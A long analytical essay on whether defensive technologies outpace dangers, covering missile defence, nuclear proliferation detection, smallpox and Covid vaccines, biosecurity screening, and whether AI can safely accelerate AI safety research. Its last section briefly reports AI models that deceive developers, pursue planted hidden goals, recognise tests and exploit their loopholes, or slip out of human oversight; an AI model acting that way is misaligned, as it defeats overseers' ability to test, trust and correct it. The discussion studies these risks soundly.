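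Orbiting interceptors are a costly defense because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If one in a thousand is close enough to hit a missile as it climbs, a defender must launch a thousand more into orbit for every missile an attacker adds at the same launch site. Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the plan in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that the plan could cause an arms race without providing the promised protection.

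Rivals have reacted much as they did fifty years ago. Russia and China jointly condemned the Golden Dome plan in May 2025 as deeply destabilising. That October, President Putin announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, both of which Russia had presented in 2018 as ways around American defences. China is also enlarging its arsenal, but it began before the plan existed, so Golden Dome can't be the original cause.

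Most of the agreements that limited this competition have ended. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and let inspectors check what satellites cannot see. Those inspections had already stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Satellites can still count silos, but the treaty's ban on interfering with them or hiding weapons from them has lapsed.

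### If submarines became easier to find

Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system, would matter less if submarines stayed hidden, since enough of them could launch more missiles than almost any shield could stop. Researchers are working on ways to find submarines, including swarms of underwater drones, more sensitive magnetic detectors, and AI that combines many faint signals. No navy has publicly shown that it can track a rival's whole submarine fleet.

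Moderate progress in detecting submarines would do little harm to a large fleet. If a country has five submarines at sea and an enemy has a separate 50 percent chance of locating each, the chance of finding all five at once is about 3 percent. That rises to 59 percent if the chance of locating each is 90 percent, and to 95 percent if it is 99 percent. Britain usually has only one submarine on patrol, so a 50 percent chance of detection is a 50 percent chance of losing its whole force at sea. Better sensors would therefore threaten small arsenals long before large ones, and push the owners of small arsenals to build more submarines or to fire sooner. Bostrom's hypothetical "safe first strike" scenario begins with such an advance.

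### Detectors against hidden bomb programmes

Detection is more welcome when the target is a country's secret attempt to build its first bomb. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between technology that helps a country hide such a programme and technology that helps others find it. AI could help with hiding by replacing scarce experts, and with detection by searching satellite images and trade records. But inspections have tended to improve in jumps, after a crisis. For example, inspectors received wider powers only after they had largely missed Iraq's secret programme, which came to light in 1991.

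The model gives hiding a score of 20 at the start and detection a score of 50. The hiders' score then rises along an S-curve towards a ceiling of 120, because even perfect advice cannot conjure up enriched uranium. Detection gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. Countries make one secret attempt every twenty years on average. The further hiding pulls ahead, the more likely an attempt is to escape notice, though inspectors always keep at least a 10 percent chance of catching it. The result is

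R = ∫ (attempts per year) × (chance that an attempt goes unnoticed) dt

over ten years. Allison and Herzog then test a "moonshot", a programme of heavy spending that adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six and makes detectors more precise. They also test what happens if a clear advantage for hiders tempts more countries to try, raising the rate of attempts up to fourfold.

| How fast hiding technology doubles at first | R, ordinary detectors | R, heavy spending | R, ordinary detectors, more countries tempted | R, heavy spending, more countries tempted |
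|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 36 months ("limited AI") | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Every 25 months ("disruptive AI") | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Every 7 months ("transformative AI") | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Heavy spending on countermeasures removes 98 percent of the risk if AI helps hiders only a little, but under 3 percent if AI helps them a great deal. The second figure rises to about 38 percent if more countries are tempted.

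R is the expected number of undetected attempts. It can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, although the article once calls it one. The probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R). In the table's worst case, this probability is 76 percent, and heavy spending lowers it to 59 percent.

Allison and Herzog chose the scores to be plausible, not as a forecast. They also discuss the more hopeful view that countries struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes, as they often have with complicated hardware. They reply that general-purpose AI is different because people everywhere already know how to use it. If AI helps countries hide nuclear programmes a lot, they expect controls on the technology itself and giving countries fewer reasons to want a bomb to help more than better detectors.

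Even the result in the most encouraging row depends on stopping the calculation at ten years. With limited AI and heavy spending, hiding scores 79.9 at that point, just below detection at 82, and overtakes it about four months later. If nobody improves the detectors again and the rate of attempts stays constant, the same formulas give an R over twenty years of about 0.44 with the heavy spending and 0.62 without it, so the spending would remove less than a third of the risk.

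## What did technical countermeasures do to biological risk?

A vaccine helped rid the world of smallpox, something no countermeasure has done for nuclear weapons. Smallpox killed at least a fifth of the people who caught it. In 1796, the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that cowpox, a much milder infection, protected people against smallpox. The last natural case came 181 years later, in 1977.

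### How smallpox ended

According to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in the World Health Organization's history of the smallpox campaign, vaccinations often failed in hot climates and many governments couldn't sustain a programme. A heat-stable vaccine had existed since the 1920s, but it was hard to make and few countries used it. In 1959, the organisation's members voted to eradicate smallpox worldwide, but set aside no special funds. The history magazine Origins puts the budget at about $100,000 a year. By 1966, the share of people living where smallpox was endemic had fallen from 59 to 31 percent.

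A second campaign against smallpox began on 1 January 1967, with $2.4 million a year, when 10 to 15 million people a year were still catching the disease. Two simple improvements made a large difference. The new freeze-dried vaccine lasted a month, while the old liquid version lasted 48 hours, and a two-pronged needle needed only a small amount of vaccine. The Soviet Union donated more than 80 percent of the vaccine, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*. With these supplies, smallpox declined even in countries with poor vaccination programmes.

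The campaign also switched to finding each patient quickly and vaccinating the people nearby. If each patient would infect five others, a country that vaccinated people at random would have to protect more than 80 percent of its population to stop the disease. Vaccinating the people near each patient can prevent most of the same infections with perhaps a few hundred doses. This worked because smallpox spread more slowly than most experts had thought. In western and central Africa, 17 of the 21 countries in the programme were free of smallpox within two years.

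Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, people without symptoms didn't pass it on, and survivors were immune for life. *Lessons and Benefits* describes this combination as unique among human infections and warns against treating the campaign as a template. The technology was old or simple, and the world could have used much of it decades earlier if governments had funded and organised the work.

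The last person to die of smallpox caught it after the disease had disappeared from nature. Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, had a darkroom above a laboratory that worked with the virus. She died on 11 September 1978, according to WHYY's *The tragic case of smallpox’s final victim*. An official inquiry led by Shooter offered several possible explanations for the outbreak but reached no definite conclusion.

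WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and countries stopped vaccinating against it. This saved money and spared people the vaccine's side effects, but it left later generations without immunity. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold official stocks of the virus. The Soviet Union, the eradication campaign's largest vaccine donor, had secretly produced smallpox as a weapon. The remaining danger comes from people, and it is worse in one respect than before because an escaped virus would now reach a population with little protection.

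### How many lives did the Covid-19 vaccines save?

The first person to receive a tested Covid-19 vaccine outside a trial did so on 8 December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the following twelve months. That figure relies on officially reported deaths, which many countries undercounted. The estimate based on excess deaths, or deaths above the number expected in a normal year, was 19.8 million.

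Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination*, arrived at only 2.5 million over a much longer period, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million. For each age group, they multiplied four numbers:

lives saved = people vaccinated × share who would otherwise have been infected × share of infections that kill × share of deaths the vaccine prevents

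The estimated number of lives saved depends heavily on these inputs. Suppose 100 million people receive a vaccine that prevents 75 percent of deaths. If 20 percent of them would have caught the virus and 1 percent of infections would have been fatal without the vaccine, it saves 150,000 lives. If those figures are 60 percent and 2 percent, it saves 900,000.

The two teams disagree most about what would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed the virus would have had the same opportunities to spread as it had in 2021. But many countries lifted restrictions because people were vaccinated. Without vaccines, governments would probably have kept some restrictions, and frightened people would have stayed at home, so this assumption makes the estimate too high. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that only 20 percent of the people vaccinated before their first infection would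 otherwise have caught the virus by November 2021. They also think Watson's team overestimated how deadly the virus was for old people and how well the vaccines worked over time.

Indirect protection explains less of the gap. Watson's model includes people who escaped infection because others were vaccinated, whereas Ioannidis's formula leaves them out. Without them, Watson's higher estimate would still be 15.5 million.

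Other models give results in between:

| Estimate | Where and when | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | 185 countries and territories, first year | 14.4 or 19.8 million |
| CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* | 141 countries, first eight months | 2.4 million |
| *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* | 12 countries, to mid-November 2021 | over 1.5 million |
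| Ioannidis and colleagues | World, to November 2021 | about 1.1 million |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | World, to October 2024 | 2.5 million |

The estimate for twelve countries is higher than Ioannidis and colleagues' estimate for the whole world over about the same period. Their figure for 2021 may therefore be too low, while Watson's is probably too high. Even the low end of the Ioannidis range, 1.4 million lives saved, would make the vaccines one of the most successful emergency countermeasures ever.

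The number of lives vaccines saved depended on how many people received them. By December 2021, 69 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with under 4 percent in low-income countries. On Watson's higher estimate, vaccines saved 66 lives per 10,000 people in high-income countries and fewer than three in low-income countries. If every low-income country had vaccinated 40 percent of its people, vaccines would have saved more than twice as many lives there.

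### What made the vaccines fast?

The first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. Much of the research behind them was not about coronaviruses. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania found a way to alter mRNA so that it caused less inflammation. The fatty particles that carry it into cells came from work on other drugs, including one that regulators approved in 2018 for a rare nerve disease. Cheap genetic sequencing allowed scientists to read the new virus's genome within weeks.

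Other research dealt specifically with coronaviruses, which caused the outbreaks of SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012. After those outbreaks, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health and several universities worked out how to stabilise the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. The vaccine makers used this method in 2020. Without this research, they could still have made mRNA quickly, but might not have known which protein to encode, or in what form. After forty years there is still no vaccine for AIDS, which shows that fast general methods are not enough when researchers don't understand how to produce immunity.

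Targeted funding also mattered. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, spent billions of dollars on trials and on manufacturing doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. An RNA scientist whose laboratory contributed to the design of Moderna's vaccine writes in War on the Rocks (2026) that coordination between government and industry made the programme possible. General progress deserves part of the credit for the vaccines, but the case fits differential development at least as well, because people had spent years preparing for a coronavirus.

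Moderna shipped its first trial doses about six weeks after the genome became public, and testing, manufacturing and approval took nearly all the remaining time until December. Even if design had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived only about six weeks earlier. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) expects AI to speed up drug development less than mathematics or computer science because drug development needs slow experiments. He also notes that a key meeting of the American drug regulator took place almost a month after the trial results for one vaccine, possibly because the agency had to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead.

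The American government has since reduced its support. In August 2025, the health department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The RNA scientist wants Congress to restore the money and the Pentagon to build factories that could make mRNA vaccines in an emergency.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent years working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

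Investigators had traced the anthrax genetically to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found the genetic evidence consistent with this link but weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. It said science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. The FBI replied that its case also rested on evidence from ordinary detective work, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory.

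If the FBI was right, the attacker got his material and skill from a defensive programme. The government responded with more programmes of the same kind. Spending on civilian biodefence rose from under $1 billion a year to several billion, and many more laboratories began to handle dangerous pathogens. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that no agency was responsible for tracking the number of such laboratories in the country.

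More defenders also mean more people who could become attackers. Suppose one in a million people with access to dangerous pathogens misuses them each year. With 1,000 such people, the chance of an attack is 0.1 percent a year, and with 10,000 it is about 1 percent. Their research makes the country safer only if it reduces other dangers by more than that. A laboratory that develops air filters or tests for known diseases may need few or no dangerous samples, so the trade-off depends on which defence a government pays for.

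### Altering pathogens to forecast pandemics

Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous to prepare for them are a more extreme case of this problem, because they may create a new danger. The 2011 experiments with H5N1 influenza started the modern argument over such work. Supporters said the virus was already killing people who caught it from birds, and that nobody knew whether it could ever spread easily between mammals. The experiments showed that it could. Supporters also hoped health agencies would watch for the mutations the experiments had revealed and choose vaccines accordingly.

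Critics replied that agencies sequence too few wild viruses, too slowly, to use such a warning well. They also argued that vaccine makers can prepare for a virus family without creating its worst member. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated from past laboratory infections that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. At that rate, ten laboratories doing this work for ten years would have a 1 to 10 percent chance of starting one. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch experiments, answered that the estimate ignored his laboratory's special precautions and that the real risk was negligible.

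The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has good estimates of the risk or the benefit. Accidents in the best laboratories are too rare to reliably estimate a chance as small as one in ten thousand. The benefit is just as uncertain, since knowledge from an experiment might improve a vaccine years later or never. But if supporters underestimate the risk, millions of people could die, which is far worse than the research money and effort lost if they overestimate the benefit.

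American policy has changed repeatedly:

- *2014:* After several laboratory accidents, and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials in a government storeroom, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.
- *2017:* The government lifted the pause. A panel in the health department would review the riskiest proposals, but it examined only a handful in the following years.
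- *2024:* The Biden administration published broader rules, which were to take effect in May 2025.
- *2025:* The day before they did, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous" work of this kind in China, Iran and countries with weak oversight. He also suspended funding for it elsewhere until new rules were ready. The White House missed its September deadline for those rules, and researchers entered 2026 without them.

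These measures mostly apply to federally funded research. A company that pays for its own experiments can largely avoid them, and other countries make their own rules.

### Finding outbreaks and cleaning the air

Some defences need no dangerous research. Infected people shed the pathogen's genetic material into sewage, so a laboratory can check a whole city for infection by testing its wastewater, without anyone having to see a doctor. The American national system covered about 40 percent of the population by 2024, but it mostly tests for known diseases. To find an unfamiliar pathogen, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and search for sequences that are becoming more common.

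In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) calculated for the research organisation RAND what such a system might need. To catch a pathogen that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, they propose reading 145 billion short genetic fragments a day from aircraft toilet waste at ten international airports, and collecting nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers.

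Early detection only provides more time to respond. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak when one person in 10,000 is infected, rather than one in 1,000, gives officials about ten extra days. Those days help only if officials believe the warning and have countermeasures ready.

Cleaner air slows the spread of airborne diseases whether or not anyone has identified them. Ventilation replaces indoor air, filters remove particles and ultraviolet light inactivates viruses. Patel and colleagues recommend that every essential workplace have equipment that provides the equivalent of 2.5 extra air changes an hour. In a well-mixed room that already has one air change an hour, this would cut the amount of virus in the air by up to 71 percent. It would help less for someone sitting next to an infected person, so they also recommend a stockpile of reusable respirators for essential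 workers.

Patel and colleagues conclude that such defences are plausible even against near-worst-case pathogens. But they deliberately assume that officials act quickly and most of the public cooperates, so their conclusion is about what the equipment could do. Actual use is limited. ASHRAE, the American society of ventilation engineers, published a standard for reducing airborne infection in 2023, but building owners generally do not have to follow it.

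### Screening DNA orders

Scientists can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Many suppliers compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If an order matches a sequence in the database, an expert decides whether to fill it. An industry group whose members screen voluntarily says they account for about 80 percent of the world market.

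Screening wouldn't necessarily stop 80 percent of attackers, because they can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. In 2024, the American government told researchers with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. Trump's order of May 2025 called for replacement rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without them.

A study in *Science* in October 2025, by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, exposed another weakness. They used AI to redesign proteins of concern so that the new versions might still work but no longer closely resembled the originals. The screening software missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's developers on an update, which caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The researchers made none of the proteins and restricted access to the details.

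This resembles fixing software flaws more than developing a vaccine, because the defenders found the weakness first and a supplier could install the update without waiting for a clinical trial. But the remaining 3 percent may matter, and the next generation of design tools will probably require another update.

The design tools themselves have few protections. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Developers could restrict the tools or the data behind them, but that would slow medical research. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Axios, 2026) describes nine safeguards that RAND proposed in August. One would let only legitimate scientists use the data most open to misuse and leave the rest public.

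### Which side has the advantage?

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND wrote the study that Bengio and colleagues cite for the attackers' current advantage in biology, which AI may increase. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises the study's five comparisons. Four favour the attacker:

- A pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine.
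- An attack costs far less than billions of doses and permanent stockpiles.
- An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a new variant, as well as the time and place. Defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- An attacker can fail and try again, while a single failure of defence could be catastrophic.

Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, but this advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

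The comparison of costs makes defence look worse than it is, because clean air and faster vaccines also prevent ordinary illness, which repays part of their cost even if nobody attacks. The number of possible pathogens matters much less for air filters than for vaccines. An attacker who fails may also go to prison. The difference in speed is harder to overcome, because faster vaccine design doesn't shorten the trials.

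The historical record is more reassuring. Sequencing a human genome has become far cheaper since 2001, and many other biological techniques have improved, without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. But as with Nielsen's planet where nobody had seen a fire, this record can't rule out a sudden change.

AI could bring such a change by giving more people expert help. Bengio and colleagues report that one system outperformed 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. In a more realistic test, AI without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks chosen to resemble weapons work, though earlier and smaller tests had found little or no effect. Some experts believe the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the practical work still stops most beginners. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the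 models would help beginners with weapons work.

In a passage quoted in *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also says he thinks attackers have the advantage, but that future technology could conceivably reverse it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) lists ways AI could help, such as spotting unusual patterns of disease, designing treatments and working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. The commission adds that the United States has "woefully underinvested" in the means to evaluate the risks.

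Governments also tend to lose interest between emergencies. The Center for Global Security Research (2026) describes nearly thirty years of "boom-and-bust" in White House attention to biosecurity, under six administrations. Supplies of protective equipment have followed the same cycle. The United States drew down its stockpile of N95 masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not fully replenished it when Covid-19 arrived.

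## Does making AI safe require building more powerful AI?

Like the virologists who altered H5N1, some AI companies argue that careful people have to create a danger in order to learn how to control it. But an AI company also sells what it studies, and each model it builds can help design the next.

### The case for building it

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company exists largely because safety researchers need to work on "frontier" models, the most capable ones of their time. Some of the worst problems, such as a model that successfully deceives its developers, might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also need large models. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, and researchers can't test this on models that argue badly. Anthropic also expects that if large models are very dangerous,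 only experiments on large models could prove it.

Another argument is that careful developers have to stay near the frontier of AI development to influence others. Anthropic hopes other companies will invest in safety research if it also makes models more useful. *The Checklist*, a plan by an Anthropic researcher, says the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. It lists dangers to that work, including a shortage of computing power, a botched training run and a missed technical breakthrough.

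Some developers also expect AI to do much of the safety research itself. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an AI about as good as a human researcher at alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers or users intend. That AI would then help to align more powerful systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this plan in *Against racing to AGI*, but note that OpenAI disbanded the team behind it in 2024 and reportedly never gave the team the fifth of the company's computing power it had promised. Google DeepMind similarly hopes to use AI to improve human oversight or make it unnecessary.

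The last argument is political. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) before authoritarian states do. AGI here means AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) combines several of these arguments with a long list of dangers, including AI systems that develop their own goals, small groups with biological or cyber weapons, and a worldwide totalitarian state. He asks for strict export controls on critical hardware and legal limits on AI surveillance. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) found these remedies more valuable than the warnings.

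Häggström attacked Amodei's essay together with Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence. He credits Amodei with writing openly about the risks, but objects that he treats pushing ahead as the only option. Amodei argues that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about its behaviour turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that if laboratory work has taught Amodei why a powerful AI would not seek power, he should explain why. Amodei's point also applies to reassuring stories, since developers can't be confident that a powerful model will be safe if nobody can predict how it will behave.

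The argument about frontier models shows that safety researchers need access to powerful AI, not that they need to build it. Outsiders can already study models close to the frontier, because the best downloadable ones are only about three months behind. They need a developer's cooperation to watch a closed model being trained or to examine it before its release, but a government could require that cooperation without wanting any developer to develop AI faster.

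### When AI help makes AI safer

AI that does safety research usually helps with other AI research too. It therefore makes the world safer only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research and people can check its results.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that makes the first condition easier to see. The *capability frontier* is the level of ability a developer has reached. The *safety range* is the highest level the developer could safely develop or deploy. The developer is safe as long as the safety range stays above the frontier.

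Suppose the safety range starts 12 points above the frontier. Without help from AI, capability rises by 10 points a year and the safety range by 7. The frontier catches up after four years, when capability has risen by 40 points. The table shows what happens if AI doubles the speed of capability research and speeds up safety research by various amounts.

| Speed of capability research | Speed of safety research | Time until the frontier catches up | Rise in capability by then |
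|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 4 years | 40 points |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 11 months | 18 points |
| Doubled | 1.5 times | 15 months | 25 points |
| Doubled | Doubled | 2 years | 40 points |
| Doubled | 2.5 times | almost 5 years | 96 points |
| Doubled | 3 times | never | no limit |

If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, the developer's AI capabilities still overtake its safety work at the same level of capability, only sooner. To prevent that, AI would have to make safety research almost three times as fast, because safety was growing more slowly to begin with.

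Speeding up dangerous and protective technology equally is still harmful if people also rely on protections that don't speed up, such as laws and international agreements. MacAskill compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to ordinary progress in a world where everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. He thinks AI could solve some of the problems it creates, but that others will arrive before anyone has an AI able to help.

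The figures in the table also hold only if every result is correct. Suppose that AI triples the output of safety research but a third of the results are wrong. If reviewers throw out the wrong ones, the safety range rises by 14 points a year instead of 21, and the frontier catches up after two years. If reviewers miss the mistakes, the frontier catches up just as soon, but the developer still believes that its models are safe and sees no reason to stop.

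Anthropic explained in its 2023 document why such mistakes could be hard to find. A chess novice can hardly ever spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Similarly, if people rely on AI because it is better at research than they are, they will find it harder to tell when it is wrong or misleading them.

### How much faster is AI research getting?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration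 to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the tests, progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Unreleased models pull it the other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so somebody who sees only public models could miss part of the acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

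Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments, and experiments need computing power too. If the two matter equally, then

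speed of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

and tripling the speed with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. For a speed-up of two to three times, the labour therefore has to grow four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra ends with a very uncertain guess of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

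Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas also has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. In the formula he uses, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. To double the speed of discovery, the company would need 3.5 times as much labour, or only twice as much if it also doubled its computing power for experiments. On this view, a government that wanted to slow the process could restrict computing power for research.

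Other measures also depend on strong assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day in spring 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Assuming the new code was as good and concise as the old, he concluded that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The staff's own estimates deserve particular caution because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small and loosely worded staff survey in its February report on the risks of automated research.

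Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusual strength of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in its organisation. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview covered by The News International in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

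Both statements may be true if the effect grew during the autumn or if the two accounts measured different things. AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much if something other than writing code was holding the research back.

### Is safety research keeping up?

METR's central figure measures how fast models improve, not how fast people learn to make them safe. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that nobody knows whether AI raises safety teams' productivity as much as other teams'. They ask companies to measure this, for example by testing AI separately on safety and capability research and by surveying staff in both areas.

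One reason to expect safety to lag is that automated research works best where a computer can quickly score the result. A company can tell whether a new training method improves a model's mathematics by giving the model problems with known answers. Chan and colleagues point out that it is much harder to tell whether a method has made a model honest or has taught it to hide dishonesty. Much of METR's evidence of acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers, where one would expect AI to help most.

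AI has done some useful safety work. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers published tests of AI agents that audit other models. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked an agent to find out what was wrong with it. A single agent succeeded in 13 percent of attempts under realistic conditions. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Running more investigations requires only computing power, so this is an advantage of automation. But the researchers could score the agents only because they had planted the goal. In an ordinary model, nobody would know whether an agent that found nothing had missed something.

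Automation might also make oversight easier. People who no longer write routine code could spend the time checking research, and AI agents leave detailed records that a company can monitor continuously. But Chan and colleagues list ways people could lose control of the process. People might have too much work to review, fail to understand it, or lose the skills they used to gain by doing it themselves. Companies might also employ fewer researchers, or use the time they save to make models more capable.

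According to Bengio and colleagues, AI models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee.

There is fairly strong evidence that capability research has sped up, at least at Anthropic, but nobody has shown that safety research is catching up. That doesn't prove that safety research is falling behind, but the argument for letting AI do it works only if safety research is ahead.

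### The argument for racing

A government might accept all this and still want to race, because it fears a hostile country's AI more than its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of this argument's assumptions, including that AGI is possible soon and that whoever controls it could dominate everybody else. They then ask whether racing, by which they mean making speed the main goal of AI policy, would be in a country's own interest.

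They start with a game between two countries. The table shows one country's payoffs (higher is better), first as a supporter of racing might see them and then after accounting for their main objections to that view.

| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races, in the supporter's view | 4 | 2 |
| Races, after the objections | 3 | 1 |

In the supporter's view, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

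Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the dangers of a race between the two countries make it less worthwhile. Alignment research might prevent an AI from seizing power, but it wouldn't stop the winner from using an obedient AI to become a tyrant, or stop a country that was losing from attacking before its rival could finish. AI that located submarines and missiles could also make nuclear war more likely. Solving these problems depends partly on negotiation and legislation, which take time.

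A race also undermines safety research. If new generations of models come out twice as often, researchers have half as long to use each one for safety work. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose much of their value, because a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop gains little from learning that a model is unsafe.

A country has less to gain from racing alone because winning might not let it dominate anybody. A rival could sabotage its data centres or steal the leading model, since no AI company can yet reliably keep out the most capable state hackers. And if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leading country might lose control of it.

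These objections weaken the case for racing but don't settle it. Even with the lower numbers, a country never does worse by racing if the rival's choice is already fixed. It gets 3 either way if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on the further claim that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race.

A calculation shows how large this effect would have to be. If the rival is certain to race when the country does, racing gives the country a payoff of 1. If q is the chance that the rival races even when the country holds back, holding back gives an expected payoff of 3 × (1 − q), which is better as long as q is below two thirds. With the supporter's original numbers, q would have to be below one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the disagreement clearly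 depends on how the rival would respond.

They think restraint would make a difference. Writing in 2025, they saw no real race to AGI and cited research that found no good evidence that China was in one. A country that races against an imaginary competitor may create a real one, and the Manhattan Project shows that governments can badly misjudge whether a rival is racing. They leave open what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless.

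Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks a narrower claim, that countries should drop safety rules to win. He says this claim depends on three assumptions: that a lead would last, that rules slow companies down a great deal, and that the extra speed would make the country more secure. Against the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that gives up its safety rules for such a lead may soon lose the lead as well.

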